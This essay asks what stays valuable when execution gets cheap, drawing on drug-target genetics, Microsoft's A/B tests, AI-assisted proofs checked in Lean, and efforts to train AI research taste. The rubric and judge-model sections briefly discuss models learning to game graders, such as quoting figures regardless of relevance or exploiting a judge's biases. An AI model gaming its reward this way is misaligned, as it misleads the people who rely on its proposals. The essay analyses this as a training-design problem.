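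Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first clinical trials to the market. When the evidence came from single-gene disorders, they were 3.7 times as likely. About 10% of all clinical programs end in approval. If 70 programs in 1,000 have genetic support, a ratio of 2.6 implies that about 16 of the 70 succeed (23%), and about 84 of the other 930 do (9%). A company would then need roughly 4 programs with genetic support, or 11 without it, for each approved drug.

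Several details suggest that this advantage comes from the choice of target rather than better execution. Researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug projects had begun, so in most cases it can't have led companies to put their best people on the supported projects. The advantage is also small in phase I, which mainly tests safety, and largest in phases II and III, which test whether the drug works. Minikel and colleagues also compared different uses of drugs whose most advanced uses had reached the same stage. The odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher for diseases with genetic support.

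The late discovery of the evidence creates a different problem, because a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* raises this possibility but notes that an earlier estimate was nearly as high, at 1.8, when it used only genome-wide studies, which scan all of a person's DNA regardless of what researchers already believe about a gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene disorders. It is less clear how much a company would gain by using other kinds of genetic evidence to choose targets in advance.

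The estimate has held up fairly well. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, got a ratio between 2.6 and 2.8 from the same data, depending on how they treated unfinished programs, and 2.9 with a carefully curated public source of trial records. When they pooled several public registries, the ratio fell to 1.5. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because 36% of pairs in the pooled records counted as successes instead of 14%, and a higher overall success rate limits how large the ratio can be.

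Genetic support is still far from a reliable way to find drugs. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of the disease are targets of drugs on the market. Genome-wide studies had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020, but these added only one more target of a marketed drug. Minikel and colleagues' ratio applies to targets that companies had already judged worth taking into clinical trials, so it measures what genetics adds to drug researchers' judgment, not how well genetics would do without that judgment.

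### AstraZeneca changes how it chooses

The drug company AstraZeneca tried to choose better projects. Between 2005 and 2010, 15% of its projects got through phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, according to BioPharma Dive. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that lack of efficacy accounted for 57% of the company's project closures in early phase II and 88% in late phase II. *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine* reports that 73% of phase II projects with a genetic link between target and disease were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43% of the rest.

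*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) sets out five questions that AstraZeneca began using in 2011 to judge projects: whether each had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Senchaudhuri, in *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D*, reports that the company also started fewer discovery programs, 76 in 2012–2016 compared with 287 in 2005–2010, and cut its large screening campaigns from 45 a year to 20. By the company's own count, the success rate from naming a drug candidate to completing phase III rose from 4% to 19%.

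A company can raise its success rate just by dropping its more ambitious projects, and could then end up with fewer drugs. The number of drugs probably didn't fall here, since 4% of 287 is about 11 and 19% of 76 is about 14. This check is rough because the success rates leave out programs that never produced a candidate.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from choosing better targets. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, point out that AstraZeneca also changed its dosing models, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing, and some of those changes are better execution. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so some of the new projects may have been easier. A company that starts so far below the industry average is also likely to recover somewhat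 whatever it does. Scannell and Bosley also see a general rise in drug approvals from about 2012. AstraZeneca's figures are consistent with a high return to choosing well, but Minikel and colleagues' comparison is much better evidence for it.

### Features that didn't help

Software companies can test their choices in weeks. In an A/B test, a website shows randomly chosen visitors either the old version or the new one, then compares how the two groups behave. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested this way improved the measure they were meant to improve. About a third made no significant difference, and about a third made things worse.

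All of these ideas had passed internal review, and engineers had built them. For two-thirds of them, flawless execution either had no effect on the measure the team had chosen or made it worse.

The tested features may not be typical, since teams are more likely to test ideas they are unsure about. Kohavi and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded there too. O'Reilly lists even lower rates, such as one idea in ten at Booking.com, but cautions that such figures cover only changes that suit experiments, such as new layouts or wording. The decision to start a company, for example, can't be A/B tested. Success also becomes rarer as a product improves. Bing (2013) reports that the rate was below a third at Microsoft's search engine, which its engineers had already tuned heavily.

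A good idea can also fail a test because its design is clumsy, since the experiment compares finished versions. Microsoft's property site tried six designs for the same "find a home" box, and the best one raised referral income by almost 10%. Some of the two-thirds that failed may therefore have addressed the right problem but been carried out badly.

People were bad at predicting which ideas would work. Of 21 people who guessed which of the six designs would win, three were right. Kohavi's team also ran a quiz on eight past experiments, each with three possible outcomes, and offered a shirt to anyone who got six right. None of the more than 200 entrants won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would average 2.7. The team wanted to show how hard prediction is and may have picked surprising cases, so the quiz probably makes people look worse at predicting than they are.

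Before Microsoft ran experiments, its managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. On the property site, the new version's results in one week were 11% better than the old version's the week before. Running the two versions side by side showed that the real improvement was about 2% and the rest was ordinary variation between weeks. A manager who relied on the first number would have overestimated their own judgment.

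### Testing in place of taste

Suppose a team has nine ideas for features. Three would each earn $50,000, three would earn nothing, and three would each lose $50,000. To keep the example simple, testing is free. The table shows the team's profit when a feature costs $10,000 to build and when AI has cut the cost to $1,000.

| | $10,000 per feature | $1,000 per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Build and launch all nine | −$90,000 | −$9,000 |
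| Build all nine, test them, keep the three good ones | $60,000 | $141,000 |
| Know in advance which three to build | $120,000 | $147,000 |

Without any way of choosing, the team loses money even when building is almost free, so the right choice is worth a great deal at either price. The taste to pick the three good ideas in advance is worth $60,000 more than testing when features are expensive, but only $6,000 more when they are cheap, because the team can then afford to build everything and use the test to choose. The test itself is worth $150,000 in both cases. This is an example of a high elasticity of substitution, because cheap attempts replace judgment.

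Drug companies can't do the same. Their final test is a clinical trial, which puts patients at risk and still takes years and a lot of money, however cheaply AI designs compounds. So when execution gets cheaper, choosing the right problem in advance keeps much more of its value in drug research than in website development.

### Better judgment or better data

Even in drug research, much of the measured benefit comes from information that has made part of the choice checkable. Minikel and colleagues identified the supported targets by matching databases, using a fixed rule for how similar two diseases had to be. A drug researcher in 1990 might have needed exceptional taste to suspect targets that a program can list today. Such rules can be simple. Genome-wide studies point to a stretch of DNA but often leave unclear which gene matters. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene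 prioritization for drug discovery* found that two more elaborate methods for identifying the gene were no better at picking out future approved targets than choosing the nearest gene.

This weakens the inference that because choice matters, human judgment is valuable. The 2.6-fold advantage comes from a particular kind of evidence, and any person or machine with that evidence can get the same advantage. Someone did have to decide that genetic studies were worth funding, but that one decision now informs thousands of others.

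Genetic evidence also leaves most of the choosing to companies. About 102,000 gene-disease pairs have genetic support by Minikel and colleagues' definition, and companies have taken only 1.1% of them into clinical trials. Some of the rest involve proteins that drugs can't easily reach, or diseases that already have good treatments. Databases have not replaced the judgment needed to pick a few dozen pairs from such a list.

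Experiments on websites depend on judgment too, because someone has to decide what to measure. Microsoft's marketing team expected three extra offers on the MSN home page to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. A test showed that visitors clicked 0.35% less with the offers on the page, but it couldn't show what a lost click was worth. The team estimated that value, partly from other Microsoft sites' figures for what a visitor was worth to them. They found that the lost clicks would cost more than the offers earned, and dropped the plan.

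Someone also has to come up with the ideas to test. Kohavi and colleagues describe an Amazon engineer, Greg Linden, who wanted to recommend products based on what was already in a customer's shopping cart. A senior marketing executive opposed the idea, and Linden was told to stop working on it. He ran an experiment anyway, and the feature was a clear success. Being able to prove that his idea was good made Linden's judgment matter more and the executive's matter less.

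### Who gets paid for a good choice

None of these studies reports what the people who made the choices earned. A good choice can be very valuable to a company or its patients without earning the chooser any scarcity rent. Much of the genetic evidence is public, so a scientist who uses it to pick targets is using information that every rival has. But companies have been slow to act on it. Of the pairs now in clinical trials, 4.8% have genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2% among those that companies have abandoned. In the few programs that did start from a genetic finding, the first trial came 13 years after the finding, on average. Someone who can persuade a company to move sooner might still earn a premium.

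Scannell and Bosley observe that a company can easily get valuable intellectual property from a new molecule, but that the field most needs good screening tests for badly treated diseases. Once everyone knows that a test predicts results in patients, competitors may be able to use it too. The inventor could then collect only a small part of its value, and too few people would work on such tests.

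Running Mann's *Kohavi's Law & Harry Potter explain why your experience and intuition suck* (2020) recounts that until November 2014, Microsoft gave out "Ship It" awards for releasing products rather than for the results. That was five years after Kohavi and colleagues had reported that most of the ideas they tested didn't help. Some managers saw the experiments as a threat to their power and their jobs, since the company paid them to choose features. They had reason to worry, because they could be paid for judgment they didn't have as long as nobody could check their choices.

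The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has asked for the withdrawal of a much-quoted paper that seemed to offer direct evidence on how AI changes the value of judgment. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student released in November 2024, reported that an AI tool helped materials scientists most if they were good at judging which of its suggestions to pursue. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT states that it has no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its results.

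## Mathematics after proofs became cheap

A drug trial or an A/B test shows only roughly whether an idea works, but a computer can check a finished mathematical proof completely. In 2026, AI also made it possible to produce proofs with little of people's time. Mathematics and theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can and can't do efficiently, are therefore good places to see what stays valuable when execution can be checked and takes people little time.

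### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points on a single line. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error is below 550, and it gives a similar limit for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

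On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Choosing the problem took no special insight, since mathematicians had ranked it among the most important in their subject for over a century, but Alpöge also chose the approach. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the matching situation in the real problem.

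From there Claude came up with more and more of the ideas. The argument uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain whose length is the square root of the range of numbers under study, or about 1,000 links for numbers up to a million. Alpöge counts tens of such surprises and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

It's hard to say how much the guidance mattered. Claude had failed at the same problem in August, but the model may have been better by November, and OpenAI had published related results in between. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

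### Trusting 17 million lines

The AI's written explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Reading it full time, at ten minutes a page, would take about 20 years. Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released only the code, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

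Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step without information about its purpose, and it rejects the whole proof if a single step fails. A longer proof therefore takes longer to check, but the result is no less trustworthy. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

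So a reader can accept the proof without trusting Claude, Alpöge or any of the 17 million lines of code, as long as they trust that the checker works and that the theorem it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both within about a day. Together with Sutherland's checks, their work covers the main ways the code could have misled people.

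| What could have gone wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted it |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two programs compared its theorem with the vetted statement |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | A list of its assumptions shows only three standard axioms |
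| The checker has a bug | Several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof |

Proof checkers can have bugs themselves. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, one of them Breitner's, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

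The statement can be short because it builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have checked carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was added to Mathlib. That happened well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit this proof.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the coded statement is false, and the kernel would reject any proof of it. A different mistake could turn a famous theorem into a trivial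 one, and the kernel would accept a proof of that.

Some statements are also long. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines from a library that AI wrote, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked its trickiest definitions carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

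### Where the main ideas came from

Three days after the Riemann proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest set of cables joining all the towns in a region. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge open problem, one that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on.

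The new algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so a network twice as large takes about twice as long. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor of less than 5 for any network anyone could build. The practical gain is therefore small at best, and the result matters mainly because people wanted to know whether linear time was possible.

Khanna and his co-authors write that an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

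Although most people wouldn't call finding the main idea "execution", the problem and the standard of success were fixed in advance, and a bad idea eventually leads to a proof that fails. An AI can therefore discard many ideas before finding a good one. Human mathematicians need taste in choosing an approach partly because a wrong one can waste years of their work. As with the website features, quick attempts and a reliable test can replace some of that taste.

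### Too many papers, too few readers

Expert readers have become scarce because proofs are easier to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member has about 50 to read, compared with about 24 for 800 submissions.

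Besides the volume of submissions, the committee worries that AI now lets people solve important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them, and that such authors can't answer basic questions about their own talks. The new rules, which the committee calls experiments, limit each author to five submissions and make all submissions public, with the authors' names. An author also has to explain the work in a 20-to-30-minute video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but STOC requires every listed author to be human.

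The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026, and called the limit a stopgap.

Even important results now hold attention only briefly. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that old problems were being solved too fast for him to write about each one, but he made an exception for the conjecture named after him. On November 25 he admitted that he had almost forgotten an AI-assisted quantum computing paper from a few days earlier that would have been a top result of 2025.

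Papers have also become worse evidence about the people who write them. Persiflage points out that a proof used to require an author who understood it. Lemire (2026) estimates in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis in a few weeks. Fortnow (2026) asks in *How Will We Judge?* whether departments that reward papers are really rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models.

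Fortnow recommends guidelines that a group of theory faculty wrote for hiring committees. Committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and should test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. The departments are in a similar position to the clients who couldn't tell careful consultants from careless ones, except that the papers may all be correct and the departments can't tell from them how able their authors are.

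### What proofs are for

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, not by filling a quota of theorems. One of his examples was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial less because people doubted it than because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

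Thurston also described his own early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved one theorem after another, and within a few years most other people left the field, although there was plenty left to discover. He thought his papers had been hard for outsiders to learn from, and that others saw little credit left to win. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving other people the ideas and tools they needed, even though this meant proving fewer theorems himself.

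AI could do to many fields at once what Thurston did to foliations, but with more theorems and even less readable papers. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked toward proving the conjecture for many years, but she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI.

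Persiflage largely shares Thurston's view and tells students that understanding is the goal. He writes of the Riemann proof, "Now the work on RH can begin." He quotes another number theorist, Brian Conrad, who told the *New York Times* that it was outrageous of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because the alternative was to throw the proof away. Thomas Hales, who proved a famous conjecture about stacking spheres, instead values above all that mathematics is consistent and that science can rely on it (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). If reliability is the aim, a checked proof is worth a lot even before anyone understands it.

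If value has moved to explanation, it may not stay there for long. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicts that people will write the enlightening versions of these proofs, but also reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge expects massive simplifications of the Riemann proof, "likely immediately". AI can make explanations easy to produce, but people still have to spend hours following them. Thurston's argument implies that those hours are valuable to mathematics, but it doesn't follow that anyone will pay for them.

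### Who chose the problems

Moshkovitz can imagine a mathematics that is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI helping them check and carry out those ideas. If she is right, value moves to choosing problems. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with that but hardly test it, because people had posed all the famous problems long before. Generations of mathematicians had decided that the Riemann hypothesis mattered and worked out what would follow from it before AI companies took it up, and anyone could use their judgment for free. The successes therefore don't show whether AI can choose a good problem, or what a company would pay somebody who can.

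That could change if famous problems start to run out. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, and Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar. Two companies working on the same problem may be a sign that famous problems are already scarce. Good new questions would then be worth more, as long as AI can't pose them too.

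Claude's failed attempt in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis is the closest of these cases to an AI choosing its own question. Anthropic had asked for the proof, but Claude returned a result on a related question about the zeta function's zeros and offered to write it up as a paper. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result raised the best known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Recognizing that a by-product is worth reporting takes a little taste, but people had also posed that question and set the record that Claude beat. These proofs don't show whether AI can develop taste in choosing research.

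The reaction to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts against the idea that only the choice of problem is still valuable, because people still valued the work of proving, at least when it was this hard. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, from Plus Maths, reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture about it in Cambridge. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember it as the moment when AI overtook them at arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

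Part of the Riemann proof's appeal was the answer itself. Anthropic had earlier turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, nearly as many as the Riemann proof has. Mathematicians already knew that Fermat's theorem was true, but the Riemann proof gave them an answer they had wanted for 167 years and couldn't get anywhere else. The nearest economic term for this is scarcity rent, which goes to whoever has the strongest model until a rival catches up. With VP and VNP, a rival caught up in less than a day. So far the reward is mostly fame, which is little guide to what the work would earn in a market.

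### Work without formal statements

Most experts can't write down what they want as exactly as Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis. A clinic, for example, has no formal statement of what it means for patients to be better off. If each idea for the clinic takes months to test, an AI can't discard a thousand bad ones to find a good one, so its inventiveness in mathematics may not carry over.

Mathematics also has goals that are hard to check. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but expect lasting damage if people do it badly. A poorly designed library could pass every check, because Lean's kernel tests whether proofs are valid, not whether definitions are useful.

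The shortage of readers extends to other fields much more easily, since it doesn't depend on formal statements. STOC's committee reports that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. In mathematics, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let anyone in the field with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers in Lean, which could spare reviewers much of the search for mistakes. But many of the ICLR submissions rest on experiments, and a reviewer who doubts an experiment has to rerun it or trust the authors, and then still has to decide whether the result matters.

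## Whether judgment can itself be made checkable

Suppose a clinic has twenty ideas for reducing missed visits but only enough money to try two. No program can check which two are best, so by Wei's law it should be hard to train an AI to choose them. Developers can get around this by substituting a question whose answers a computer can grade. They can score each idea against a list of good qualities, train a model to imitate experts' choices, or train it on records of how past ideas turned out. The model learns to answer the substitute question, which helps the clinic only if the two questions usually have the same answer.

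### Rubrics

A rubric divides a vague quality into items that a grader can score separately. An expert at the clinic might give a proposal two points for using the clinic's own figures, one for a realistic cost estimate and one for naming somebody to do the work. During training, the model writes many proposals, a second model scores each proposal on every item, and the proposal's total becomes its reward.

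A bad idea can earn all four points. Training strengthens whatever earns points, so the model may learn to quote the clinic's figures whether or not they support the idea. Experts can add an item to block each trick, but only after they notice it.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight to find faults in a rubric for proposals in quantum research. An AI model scores each proposal for generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity, using only what people knew when the proposal was new. The researchers compare these scores with reference scores that also take later evidence into account. Where the two differ a lot, another model revises the rubric. If a high novelty score rested only on the proposal's own claims, for instance, the revised rubric may require better evidence. The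 researchers keep a revision only if it passes a test on proposals they had set aside.

Even with perfect scores, someone has to decide how much each quality matters. Suppose proposal A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, while proposal B scores 2 and 4. A researcher who counts novelty double prefers A, by 12 points to 8. One who counts generality double prefers B, by 10 to 9. Fan and colleagues found that real researchers sometimes disagreed in this way about the same pair of proposals. Their system could learn a researcher's preferences from just 15 comparisons. It can therefore predict whether a proposal suits that person's taste, but its predictions don't show whether the taste is good.

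### Judge models

Experts can often recognize good work without being able to write a rubric for it. Developers can instead show them many pairs of proposals, ask which one in each pair is better, and train a judge model to predict their answers. The judge can then grade far more attempts by another model than the experts could.

A judge model inherits the flaws of the choices it imitates, and experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often they disagree about AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with members of the other pair about 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences they held with strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons in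 which the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and *TASTE* estimates agreement on these at 77%.

The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the comparisons. Most models did little better than chance, though with only 92 comparisons each result could be off by about ten percentage points. The experiment shows that this kind of taste hasn't come automatically with general ability, but a trained judge might still succeed, since nobody had trained these models to predict the researchers' answers. Keeping only the clear cases made the benchmark more reliable but left out close calls, where a research group most needs help.

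Judge models can also be biased in a consistent direction. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviewers do. A model trained to score well with such a judge would tend to produce sound but unoriginal ideas. More training can make this worse, because the model gets better at finding whatever the judge overrates.

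### Predicting which idea will work

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training on results instead of opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and recorded which had won on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. It picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about half before training.

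Wen and colleagues also tested specialists in language processing, who choose research ideas for a living, on 45 of the pairs. Five specialists voted on each pair. The majority was right about 22 pairs, no better than chance, while the AI system was right about 29. The best specialist on each topic did better, with 27 right in all, but Wen and colleagues picked those specialists by their answers on these same pairs. The sample is small, and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

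The system's accuracy was only 63.6% on unpublished projects, which included AI-generated ideas. That is the more relevant figure for someone deciding what to try next. Researchers seldom publish failures, so a predictor trained on papers has few examples of the ideas it most needs to reject. Such a predictor also goes out of date. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7% after the same training, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is partly because it contained less information about recent research.

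*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models, which could help researchers decide which ideas to test first.

### Learning from citations

Most fields don't have benchmarks for deciding which of two ideas is better, but nearly all have citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. They trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without special training.

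Tong and colleagues then used a judge of this kind to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A panel of three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

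The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high long-term impact, and it measures impact by citations, so its results are mainly about popularity. The judge isn't given a paper's experiments, so it can learn which topics and claims attract other researchers but not whether the claims are true. It also predicted which papers would get more attention online with 86.3% accuracy, as expected of a judge of popularity. However, it picked which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores 88.5% of the time, and reviewers do read the experiments. Popularity and worth clearly overlap, but none of these tests measures how much. The ideas that the second model proposed were also never carried out.

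Citations also take years to build up and partly reflect the prestige of the journal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) therefore trains models on which journal accepted each paper. This information is available sooner but is still the opinion of editors and reviewers.

### When people carry out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well ratings of ideas predict results. Experts had rated ideas about prompting language models, and scored those from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, higher than those from human experts. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of about 100 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are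 out of 10.

| | Score for the idea | Score for the finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| AI ideas, excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 |

The AI's ideas lost their whole lead and ended up slightly behind the human ones. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the AI's ideas fell significantly further on every measure.

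The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that some methods hardly improved on simple alternatives or needed a lot of computing. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers by promising studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests to save time and money. Leaving out the six ideas where this happened didn't change the conclusions.

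This is a serious problem for judge models. Ratings of an idea were mostly weakly related to ratings of the finished project, and the AI ideas that excited reviewers most tended to produce less exciting projects. A model trained to earn high ratings for its proposals could therefore get better at writing proposals without having better ideas. Today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the weak link between ratings and results also reflects the human reviewers' judgment.

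### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models against measured results. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes all the code, which separates taste from programming skill. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same AI programmer and 40 hours on one specialized chip.

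Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with an error range of about 1.2 to 4.4. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

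In the spring, Greenblatt had found AI's taste poor in many domains and slow to improve. The two findings are compatible, because these tasks involve only the part of taste that is easiest to check. Somebody else has chosen the problem, and a quick score shows whether each experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions.

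*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problem. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with researchers' papers in the same areas. The proposals covered many of the same broad directions as the papers but did worse at turning them into concrete approaches. A mismatch alone doesn't show that the AI has poor taste, because an AI with better taste than the field would also match it poorly. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests they were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

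The studies differ most in what they treat as the right answer.

| Study | Right answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Experts' preferences between proposals | Expert opinion before any results |
| Wen and colleagues | The method that won on more benchmarks | Worth, as far as the benchmarks capture it |
| Tong and colleagues | The paper with more citations | Popularity among researchers |
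| Si and colleagues | Reviews of finished projects | Expert opinion informed by results |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Scores on hidden test data | Worth, once someone has fixed the problem |
| *IdeaTaste* | The papers a community writes | Agreement with other researchers |

AI did better than human experts only in the two studies that used measured performance. Wei's law predicts this, because a computer could check the answers only in those studies.

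### Professional work without an answer key

Outside research, several benchmarks use tasks that people do for pay and have people grade the results. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, experienced professionals compare an AI's work with that of a person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. At its launch, long before the current models, they rated the best AI's work at least as good as the person's in just under half of the comparisons.

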